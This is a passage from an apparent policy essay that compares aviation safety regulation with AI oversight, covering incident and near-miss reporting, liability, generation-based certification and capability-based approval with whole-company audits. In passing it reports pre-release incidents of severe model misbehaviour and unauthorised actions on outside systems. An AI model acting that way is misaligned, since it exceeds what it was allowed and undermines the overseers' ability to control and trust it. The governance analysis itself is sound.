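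A duty to report therefore does not guarantee that anyone will hear about precursors. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses separate criteria for legal reporting duties and explicit coverage of near misses. California could extend its definition to unauthorised actions on outside systems, whether or not they did damage. But this would bring in a large number of minor reports, which have proved hard to screen in aviation.

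Lawyers and safety specialists also want different things from a report. Kierans and colleagues want better documentation partly so that courts can establish who is liable. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who proposes improving the European Union's AI reporting rules by separating reports from liability and adding independent investigators. Companies that expect their reports to be used in court have a reason to write less. Aviation partly resolves the conflict by protecting individuals who report mistakes while leaving companies open to prosecution, as Airbus and Air France found in 2026.

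### Could regulators certify each generation?

Under a system modelled on the type certificate, a developer would need approval before releasing each new generation of model, with a lighter review for smaller updates. The main argument in favour is that somebody outside the company would have to examine the evidence before the public relied on the model. The developer would also have to write down its assumptions, including what the model can reach and who is watching it, so that a regulator could challenge them. Because AI models are cheap to test, the review would be quicker than an aircraft's, and the delay might be modest.

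The first objection is that "generation" is harder to define for AI models than for jets. Airbus could sort its jets by visible equipment, but AI developers choose their own version numbers, and the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows that behaviour can change sharply within a single major version. A company could also present a major change as an update to get the lighter review, much as the common type rating encouraged Boeing to keep the MAX close to older 737s. Even an unchanged model can become riskier if its developer connects it to new software.

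Timing is a more serious problem. All four incidents Anthropic assessed in September happened during its pre-release tests, so a certificate issued at release would have come too late. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public. They propose auditing the whole company, including its security and internal use of AI. Auditors would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and look again after a new release or a serious incident. Findings would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held.

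The two highest of that proposal's four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. An approval based on today's tests might also create false confidence, since Anthropic's own pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Certification could still work if regulators tied it to a model's new abilities rather than to its generation. They would require fresh evidence for each new permission, such as acting on outside websites, making payments or running for a day without supervision, even if the model itself had not changed. The same approach would have singled out MCAS. Because this approach would miss abilities that nobody knew the model had, regulators would also need authority to suspend an approval as soon as one was discovered.
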